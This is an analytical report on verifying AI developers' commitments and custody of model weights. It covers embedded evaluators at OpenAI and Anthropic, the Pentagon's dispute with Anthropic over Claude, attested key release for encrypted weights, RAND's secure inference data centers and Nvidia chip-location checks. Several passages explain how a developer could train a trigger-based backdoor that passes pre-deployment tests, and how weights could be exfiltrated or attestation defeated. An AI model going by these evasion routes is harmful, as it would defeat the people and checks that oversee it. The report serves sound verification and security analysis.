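The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap.

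That argument seems reasonable for research methods, but it would be much weaker for a pause. An evaluator could report that no job had trained a given model between two dates without revealing anything about how the model works.

OpenAI's terms for assessors have also improved since the summer. In the pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, but Apollo can now explain how redactions limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

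He also thinks the agreements fall short of the September 12 pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

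The limits on interviews would matter a great deal for checking a pause, because an employee who knows about an unlogged training run may not be on the approved list. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, so readers can at least see that there is a gap.

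OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

Critics have also pointed to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees. The three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI's published reply covered the evaluation program but not the dismissals. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI fired them for supporting outside evaluation, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

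The evaluators' independence is also in doubt, since the companies choose who evaluates them. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its need for continued access may be a bigger problem than money. Four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and any of them could refuse next time.

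Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Goodfire has closer commercial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire's refusal to sell suggests some independence, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

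### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Even a perfect check would only show the relying party whether a company is keeping its current promise, and the company can change a voluntary promise. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The first version made an exception for an extreme emergency involving a reckless actor, and later ones said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection.

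Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that stopping alone while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. It also said that a single company would struggle to meet the strictest safeguards without industry-wide coordination.

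The argument has some merit. A pause by one company does little to reduce the overall risk if its rivals continue at full speed, and the company may lose influence over how the industry develops. Amodei made a consistent proposal in his September essay, where he called for companies to slow down together. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the original promise, and a pledge to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage.

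The new condition is also harder to check than the old one. An evaluator would need to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its competitors' best models, including unreleased ones, to know whether Anthropic has a significant lead. METR can't determine this from its access at Anthropic, and Anthropic itself may not know.

Anthropic still paused some of its training environments in the summer, six months after it dropped the pledge. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, but the relying party can't count on it. If Anthropic had to announce any weakening of its policy six months before the change took effect, and an embedded evaluator could confirm that it was following the old rules until then, governments and rival companies would at least have time to respond.

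## Model copies held by the US government: Los Alamos and the Pentagon

In the cases so far, the company that made a promise also held the weights. When a company installs a model on a classified government network, the government also holds a copy, and the company can no longer see what happens to that copy. Two such arrangements are partly public: OpenAI's with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

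### OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US National Laboratories (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). OpenAI planned to work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The o-series models were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

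By August 28, the machine had moved and was running OpenAI's o3, according to a second announcement from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Researchers would use it for national security work, such as studying how plutonium ages. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2025) describes the same launch but mentions only "o-series" models.

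Since o3 runs on Venado's own chips, a copy of its weights must be in the machine's memory and presumably also on government storage. Beyond that, the four announcements contain almost nothing about custody. OpenAI and the government did not disclose in them:

- how the weights reached Venado, or whether OpenAI encrypted them
- who may copy, retrain or update them
- whether the laboratory must return or delete them when the agreement ends
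- who, if anyone, would check

The agreement may well settle these points, but the announcements don't include its terms. They also leave open whether o3 was the first model on the machine or replaced an earlier one, and what happened to any earlier copy.

OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and said that its researchers with security clearances would consult on safety. Some OpenAI staff may therefore know a fair amount about how the laboratories use the model. It is unclear whether they take part in the review or could block a use. Consulting on safety is also a separate task from counting copies.

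### The dispute over Claude

Much more is public about Anthropic's arrangement, because Anthropic sued. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. That July, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

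That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

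Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two laws. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

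Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case for the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its "redlines". He wrote that the military would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic replied that it could not do this. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a March court filing by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who wrote that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". He also wrote that its staff cannot log into a military system, and that it can supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approve. Newsday reported that Anthropic told an appeals court in Washington the same thing in a 96-page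 filing in April.

Anthropic also says that a deployed model's weights do not change with use and that the company cannot patch them like ordinary software. To change the model, it has to train a new one. The Pentagon then tests the new model and decides whether to install it.

### The government's answer and the rulings

The government did not produce evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and by the summer it had stopped defending that claim. It argued instead that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". This is a better argument, because locking Anthropic out of the finished copy does not remove a flaw that Anthropic trained into the model before delivery.

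Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, was not persuaded. She noted that the Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it and had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. It had also audited the Anthropic technology already in its systems for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had violated one of the two laws that Hegseth relied on.

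The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the other law and sided with the Pentagon on September 25 by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ. The law at issue in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motives, manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" further changes of this kind, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

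This reasoning does not depend on a back door, so Anthropic could lose even if it is right about the kill switch. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading could cover any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that the reading could cover a developer who can push software updates, or a service that can cut off a customer for not paying.

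On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

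In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defense work. The 180 days in the March memo would have ended on September 1, but in late September ETV Bharat still described the removal as ongoing. On November 20, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he answered, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of the interview. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, or the possibility that every copy is still on the Pentagon's drives.

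### What each side cannot see

The Pentagon wants proof that Anthropic cannot access its systems, while Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude or whether it deletes its copies when the contract ends.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records for them. It may therefore learn about military use mostly from conversations. The Pentagon held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Dario Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

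The arrangement also has almost no breakout time. The Pentagon already has the weights and the chips to run them, so it could start using Claude for a prohibited purpose the same day it decided to, and Anthropic might never find out.

Many measures that would help one side would hurt the other. If Claude sent usage logs to Anthropic, or stopped working when the contract ended, Anthropic could enforce its terms, but the Pentagon would see either as the outside control it fears. Technical locks that travel with the weights, the subject of the next section, have the same problem. The alternative is for Anthropic to trust people and records inside the government.

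### Checking that the company cannot reach in

The Pentagon's problem is easier because it controls the machines. It can compare hashes of the weights over time, block outside connections and log every attempted connection.

Engineers should also examine the software that runs the model. Weights are only numbers, so a remote kill switch would have to be in the surrounding code, such as a check that stops the model unless the vendor renews its license. These checks can convince the Pentagon without requiring it to trust Anthropic.

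These checks cannot find harmful behavior that was in the weights from the beginning. Tests before deployment are meant to catch it. According to the California order, Pentagon staff and cloud providers give each new Claude model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its behavior with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not supervise the tests.

Such tests are good at finding common faults. By the sampling rule in the first section, 300 random prompts have a 95% chance of exposing a model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts. If the model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, testers need about three million prompts for the same chance.

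A developer intent on sabotage could train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular code phrase or a date after the tests are over. Testers who never used the trigger would see nothing wrong, however many realistic prompts they tried.

This limit gives some support to the appeals judges. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the limit applies to every vendor's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other. The restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude are the easiest to find by testing, because Claude refuses the restricted tasks, and the Pentagon can then decline to install it.

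So test runs should convince a customer that already has reasonable trust in the developer, and they evidently convinced Judge Lin, but they will not convince a customer that suspects sabotage. An outside assessor could better address that suspicion if allowed to examine the training data and checkpoints before delivery, as some embedded evaluators now are.

### Checking that the government deleted its copy

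Nobody can prove that an ordinary file has been deleted, so Anthropic or OpenAI can only reduce the chance that a copy remains or make it riskier to lie about one.

**An inventory** would list every place where the government has stored the weights, including servers, backups, test machines and contractors' systems. Without one, even an honest agency might miss a copy. Suppose a model has copies on 50 servers, in two backups and at one contractor. If staff erase each copy properly 99% of the time, independently, the chance that they erase all 53 is 0.99^53, or about 59%.

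Staff could check the inventory by searching their drives for files with the same hash as the original. The search would miss a drive in a safe and any copy that someone had encrypted, compressed or retrained. An inventory would mainly help the agency's own managers tell whether the job is finished, since for the company it would only be another declaration by the holder.

**A deletion certificate** is a signed statement that the agency has destroyed its copies. It is useful in a legal dispute because it names a responsible official and may expose them to penalties for a knowingly false statement. It would satisfy a company that trusts the agency's good faith and mainly worries about carelessness. But the signer can vouch only for copies they know about, and the company cannot test the statement.

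National Law Review reports that defense contractors have been asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. A contractor could truthfully sign such a statement while keeping files it no longer uses. Lawyers are also unsure how far the ban extends, for instance whether it covers a human resources tool that runs on Claude.

Encryption could make a certificate more credible. If the agency had only ever stored the weights encrypted, it could make every stored copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, by destroying the key. But a key is typically 32 bytes, which makes it even easier to copy than the weights. The agency also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone could save the decrypted weights then.

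**Cleared auditors** are outsiders whose security clearances let them inspect classified systems. They could compare the inventory with storage logs and backup schedules, run the hash search themselves, and watch staff destroy the drives. They could also read Claude Gov's risk scores and a sample of the prompts, which would give Anthropic its first independent evidence of how the model is used. OpenAI has cleared researchers at Los Alamos, so a company's own staff can get some access, but the government would probably accept a neutral auditor more readily than employees of a company it calls a security risk.

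Such an audit could convince the company if it had a say in choosing the auditor. The public would learn little, because most of the findings would be classified. The larger gap is that even auditors with clearances could miss a copy. Agencies divide secret work into compartments and admit only people who need to know about each one, so the copy could be in a program the auditors didn't know existed.

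**Inspectors general** audit a government agency from within and report to both Congress and the agency's head. The Pentagon has one, as does the Energy Department, which is responsible for Los Alamos. They have broader access than a hired auditor and can take complaints from employees, which may be the most likely way for a hidden copy to be discovered. Congress, and probably much of the public, would take their findings seriously.

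Anthropic would have more reason for doubt. An inspector general chooses what to investigate, and a company cannot order an audit. The defense secretary can by law stop an audit that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, although he must give Congress his reasons. President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. A finding that cleared the Pentagon might not reassure the company much in a dispute that the president and the secretary had started.

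A company has the most leverage before it delivers the weights, when it can still insist on an inventory, an auditor and a deletion date. Amodei offered several times during the negotiations to help the Pentagon move off Claude, and those offers would have been a good time to agree on such terms. After delivery, a company can do little except sue or withhold its next model. The threat to withhold a model is weak against a customer that has banned the company's products, though the government's continued interest in Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, suggests it still has some force.

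## Encrypted weights that open only on approved hardware

A company would keep more control over the weights it delivers to customers if it encrypted them and gave the key only to machines it had approved. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells software for running AI inside protected hardware, published an open standard for doing this, called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, it consists of a developer-preview specification, a software kit and a public set of 91 tests. The company that made the model approves a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them.

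OPAQUE wants to stop customers from copying the weights of valuable models that they run on infrastructure they control, including "sovereign clouds" that stay within one country's borders. A contract alone does not prevent this. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, says that existing products protect the customer, while WCM "protects the model from the customer".

### What the protected hardware does

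A machine has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, as Anthropic notes in a white paper with the security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. The builder therefore wants the weights decrypted where the customer cannot read them.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Software inside the TEE runs normally, but an administrator who tries to read its memory from outside gets only encrypted data.

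Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so isolating the main processor (CPU) is not enough. Nvidia's H100 and later data-center GPUs have a confidential mode, which blocks the rest of the machine from reading a protected region of the GPU's memory. The weights travel encrypted between the CPU and the GPU.

This technology is generally called confidential computing, and it is past the experimental stage. VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 18% of organizations already used it in production and another 57% were running pilots. Anthropic describes it as part of its effort to protect Claude's weights.

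### How a machine gets the key

In WCM, a service called the key broker holds the decryption key. The builder first encrypts the weights, gives the broker the key and the conditions for releasing it, and sends the customer the encrypted file. The customer can copy this file as often as it likes, because the copies are useless without the key. The exchange then goes roughly as follows:

1. The customer starts the program that will run the model inside a TEE. The program asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
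2. The program creates a pair of transport keys. The private one stays inside the TEE, and anyone may see the public one.
3. The hardware measures the program, which means that it computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
4. The CPU signs a statement that contains the challenge, the measurement and the public transport key. If the builder's conditions require it, the GPU provides signed evidence too.
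5. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether the manufacturer has revoked any of those certificates, and whether the challenge is the one it just issued. It also compares the measurement with the builder's conditions.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the public transport key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
7. The program recovers the decryption key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

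The measurement in the third step often covers more than one program. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a system that hashes the firmware, the bootloader (which starts the operating system) and critical system files as the machine starts. If anyone modifies one of these, the recorded values change.

The certificates let the broker recognize chips it has never dealt with. The manufacturer guards a root key and uses it to certify other keys, which in turn certify the key in each chip, so the broker needs only the root's public key to check any chip. If the manufacturer learns that a chip's key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate, and the broker will then refuse that chip.

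The statement has to contain all three items under one signature, because a dishonest customer could exploit the absence of any of them. Without the challenge, the customer could save a valid statement and send it again after changing the machine. Without the measurement, the customer could run a different program on genuine hardware that saves the weights to an ordinary disk. Without the transport key, the customer could forward a genuine statement from an approved machine and have the broker send the decryption key to a different machine.

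NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes almost the same sequence, with evidence from the CPU and the GPU tied to the same challenge. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, adds a way to protect the weights from tampering. It uses authenticated encryption, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file.

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved program with a bug that let an administrator save the weights to disk would still pass every check in the list. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* advises that high-assurance uses may still need a review of the source code, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program, so an auditor can confirm that the hash in the builder's conditions belongs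 to the code the auditor read.

WCM is meant to let a builder decide which hardware may decrypt its weights, and where. The exchange above establishes what kind of chip is requesting the key, but separate location checks, which the next section covers, are needed to establish which country the chip is in.

### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100, and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This agreement is useful in a standard because different companies' software will have to work together, but both builds could still have the same security flaw.

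The public materials test much less than this. Help Net Security reports that the introductory demonstration uses no protected hardware and runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

The 91 conformance checks have the same limit. They are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks, and all of them test the protocol's logic against made-up certificate roots. None of them cryptographically verifies a GPU. Passing all 91 shows that the software's logic works as written, but not whether a particular server can keep the weights secret. To find that out, the developer has to run a separate test on the server it plans to use.

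Even if the hardware run went as OPAQUE says, it used only one H100, so it did not test what a frontier model would require. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them just to hold its weights. The broker would have to check every GPU, and the links between them would also need protection.

OPAQUE also has an interest in the outcome. A February funding round that included Intel's investment arm valued the company at about $300 million (OPAQUE, 2026). Publishing the standard and its tests at least lets others look for mistakes. An independent test on dozens of GPUs, with real certificates and someone trying to extract the weights, would be much better evidence than anything OPAQUE has reported.

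### Taking access away again

The builder can later withdraw access by telling the broker to stop issuing keys. The broker ties each key to one launch of the program, so the customer has to request a key again whenever it restarts a server or adds a new one. After a withdrawal, those requests fail, and only programs that already have the key can use the encrypted file on the customer's disk.

Refusing the next key does not stop a model that is already running, because its weights are decrypted in protected memory. Suppose a customer runs a model on 40 servers and restarts each one every 30 days, at evenly spaced times. Fifteen days after keys are withdrawn, about 20 servers would still be running the model. The customer could keep using it for longer by not restarting those servers, and would then lose them only as they crashed or broke down.

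The builder could close most of this gap by writing an expiry date into the approved program. For example, the program might erase the weights and stop unless the broker renewed its permission every 24 hours. If the customer removed this rule, the program's measurement would change and the broker would not release the key. MITRE's draft covers this kind of repeated attestation, including what should happen when a machine reboots.

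Under an expiry rule, the program needs a clock that the customer cannot set back, and a long network failure would stop the model even if nobody had done anything wrong. A shorter interval gives the builder faster control but makes such an accidental shutdown more likely. Some customers would refuse any interval, probably including the Pentagon, which feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off.

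Much depends on who runs the broker. In the version NVIDIA describes, the key service can be on the customer's premises, which protects the customer from network failures and from a builder that changes its mind. But a customer that controls the service could also ignore an order to withdraw access. A neutral third party could run it instead, or several parties could each hold part of the key, which the section on recall covers.

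A broker cannot withdraw a copy of the weights that someone has already decrypted and taken out of the protected environment. That copy is an ordinary file that runs on any suitable machine without a key. A leaked decryption key is just as bad. The builder can encrypt the weights again under a new key, but the old key still opens every old copy of the encrypted file.

The builder would then have about as little control over its model as a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Microsoft and Nvidia say in a joint paper on such "open-weight" models that anyone with the weights can change or remove the model's safety behavior, and that the provider's own safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" (quoted in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

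### A customer that wants the weights

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing hardware, and OPAQUE cites their work without claiming to have solved the problem. The broker has no defense against a successful attack. It would accept a signature made with an extracted signing key and send the decryption key as if the chip were intact. Revocation helps only after the manufacturer learns of the attack.

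This matters more for WCM than for most uses of confidential computing. A cloud company that attacked its own servers to read a customer's data would risk its whole business, so the hardware mostly has to stop rogue employees and hackers. Under WCM, a customer that wants to keep a model has a stronger motive to attack the hardware. It may also own the building, and it can work on the chips for years without anyone watching.

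The risk also grows with the number of customers, because they all hold the same weights and one successful attack exposes the model for good. Suppose 1,000 customers each independently have a 0.1% chance per year of having the weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a builder should be much more selective about customers for a dangerous model than for an ordinary one.

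*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also notes that TEEs offer some security but were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside one sealed boundary. The device would have no general-purpose software and would accept only a few kinds of request, such as running the model on a given input, which would remove many potential sources of bugs. The module is still a proposal, and chipmakers would have to build a new product.

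### RAND's secure data centers

In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, the research organization RAND proposes protecting the whole building where trained models run. The design is meant to protect the models against the most capable states, a standard RAND calls Security Level 5, the highest on a scale it introduced in 2024. The design combines three methods.

The first is partitioning, in which the designers divide the site's systems into separate realms with tightly controlled connections between them. An attacker who takes over the realm that receives users' questions should then be unable to reach the one that stores the weights.

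RAND also uses data diodes, which are hardware links that can carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a light sensor at the other, so there is physically no way to send anything back. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, use the same idea for a terminal that receives data but has no return path to any outside network. Their terminal shows its answers to the person in front of it. (They have filed for a patent on parts of their design.)

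A data center with remote users needs an outgoing link for answers, and that link could also carry stolen weights. Its capacity limits how fast they could be sent out. If 1,000 people use the model at once and each receives 50 four-byte pieces of text a second, their answers need 1.6 megabits per second. If the link were limited to that rate, an attacker who took it over completely would need about 116 days to send out two terabytes of weights, and users would notice on the first day that their answers had stopped. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second, the same theft would take less than four and a half hours.

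The third method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its written specification. Testing cannot provide this assurance for most components. A circuit with a single 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A proof can cover every input, but it covers only what is in the specification and is practical only for fairly simple designs. This is probably why RAND wants minimal, purpose-built features, and why its method runs from the concept to the circuit.

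These choices make the site awkward to use. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as operating constraints. Presumably, a model there could not browse the web or use most online tools, and staff could not quickly update software or freely admit repair crews. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit the design's general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

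Software that nobody can change is partly an advantage for custody, because an auditor's inspection stays valid for longer. An ordinary cloud service, by contrast, may change its code every day.

RAND says that such sites "can be built today with proven technologies". It also recommends that interested parties start on detailed design and prototypes, so "today" refers to the components and not to a site that anyone has built. Scher and Thiergart cite RAND's earlier work for a less optimistic estimate, that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years. But that estimate concerned the security of weights in general, while RAND's new design covers only finished models running on fixed software.

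A company could protect its weights against weaker attackers much sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls against organized crime and insiders, and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. This level would suit a customer that the builder considers honest but possibly careless.

### Who has to be trusted

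From the builder's point of view, the two designs depend on different people:

| | Weight Custody Manifest | RAND's secure data center |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | Must guard its signing keys and build isolation that works | Must deliver hardware that nobody has tampered with |
| Software authors | Must write a program that never lets the weights out | Must specify the right properties and prove them correctly |
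| Gatekeeper | The key broker must follow the builder's conditions | Site security must control who and what enters |
| Operator | May be dishonest, but must not succeed in attacking the hardware | Must keep the partitions and one-way links in place |

The last row matters most for a voluntary arrangement. RAND's design is meant to keep foreign intelligence services out. It protects less well against an operator that changes its mind, since whoever runs a building can eventually rewire it. WCM was designed for an operator that the builder doesn't trust, but it protects least against one with a laboratory and plenty of time.

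Combining attestation with physical security would cover part of each one's weakness. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, proposes extending attestation to an entire data center and adding physical security that outsiders can verify, such as tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. The cameras would make it harder for an operator to work on a chip unnoticed, and attestation would show whether the approved software was still running. Scher and Thiergart also think that security around the weights gives no protection against insiders unless another party can verify it.

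The customer also has to trust the model provider. In NVIDIA's version, the provider supplies the software image that runs inside the TEE, and this software has access to every question the customer asks. The customer can limit the risk because it controls the software's inputs and where the outputs go. It could also block all outside connections except the one to the broker.

The customer must also accept the weights as they are. Attestation can confirm that the builder approved them, but the Pentagon's remaining worry about Claude was that Anthropic might train a flaw into the model before delivery. The project by Aguirre and Millet, a collaboration between the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security, partly addresses this problem. It used a security chip found in most servers to produce a signed record linking a model's weights to the code and data used to produce them.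 A customer with access to the data could then check it against the record. The 2024 prototype covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), no third party had audited it, and it could not detect deliberately poisoned data.

OPAQUE has since announced TRACE, a format for recording what happens after delivery. OPAQUE (2026) says that TRACE, which it contributed to the Linux Foundation in August, provides hardware-backed evidence of what software ran, which policies governed it and which tools an AI agent used. If this works as claimed, a customer could show a builder that it had kept to the agreed uses without handing over its prompts. Both sides would first have to agree on policies that software can check, and it would be hard to write "no mass surveillance" as such a policy.

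Encryption and secure buildings do not restrain the company that trained the model, because it has the original unencrypted weights. If that company promised not to use one of its own models, encrypting the file and giving someone else the key would not prove that the file is the only copy.

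## Exported Nvidia chips and the checks on where they are

US export rules limit where Nvidia's most advanced chips may go, and a foreign buyer has to keep them there. Unlike a file of weights, a chip is in only one place at a time, so a verifier who finds it in Malaysia also shows that it isn't in China. The relying party is the US government, mainly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Avellar writes that a small budget and outdated technology limit what BIS can check, so the most workable methods depend on help from private companies, most importantly Nvidia.

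### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, a tool that data-center operators can use to monitor their chips. TRT World reported that installation was optional and that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether this would help against smuggling.

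The tool became generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data from the chips without changing anything and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It works with three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but includes attestation only for the newer two. A report about a Hopper chip such as the H100 is therefore weaker evidence of which chip sent it.

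On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its tool for verifying where chips are. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia described a secure tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that the company would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

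The figure of 100,000 shows that the software works on a large scale, but not that it covers the chips most at risk of smuggling. Those customers installed the software before Nvidia required it, and honest operators had the least reason to refuse.

TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how it would verify locations during audits. Nvidia also has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

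Nvidia's best means of enforcement is probably to refuse further sales. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, who said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. This incentive works on companies that want to keep buying, but it does little to stop a front company that buys once and disappears. An operator could also remove the software later. Nvidia would notice that the reports had stopped, but the chips would presumably keep working.

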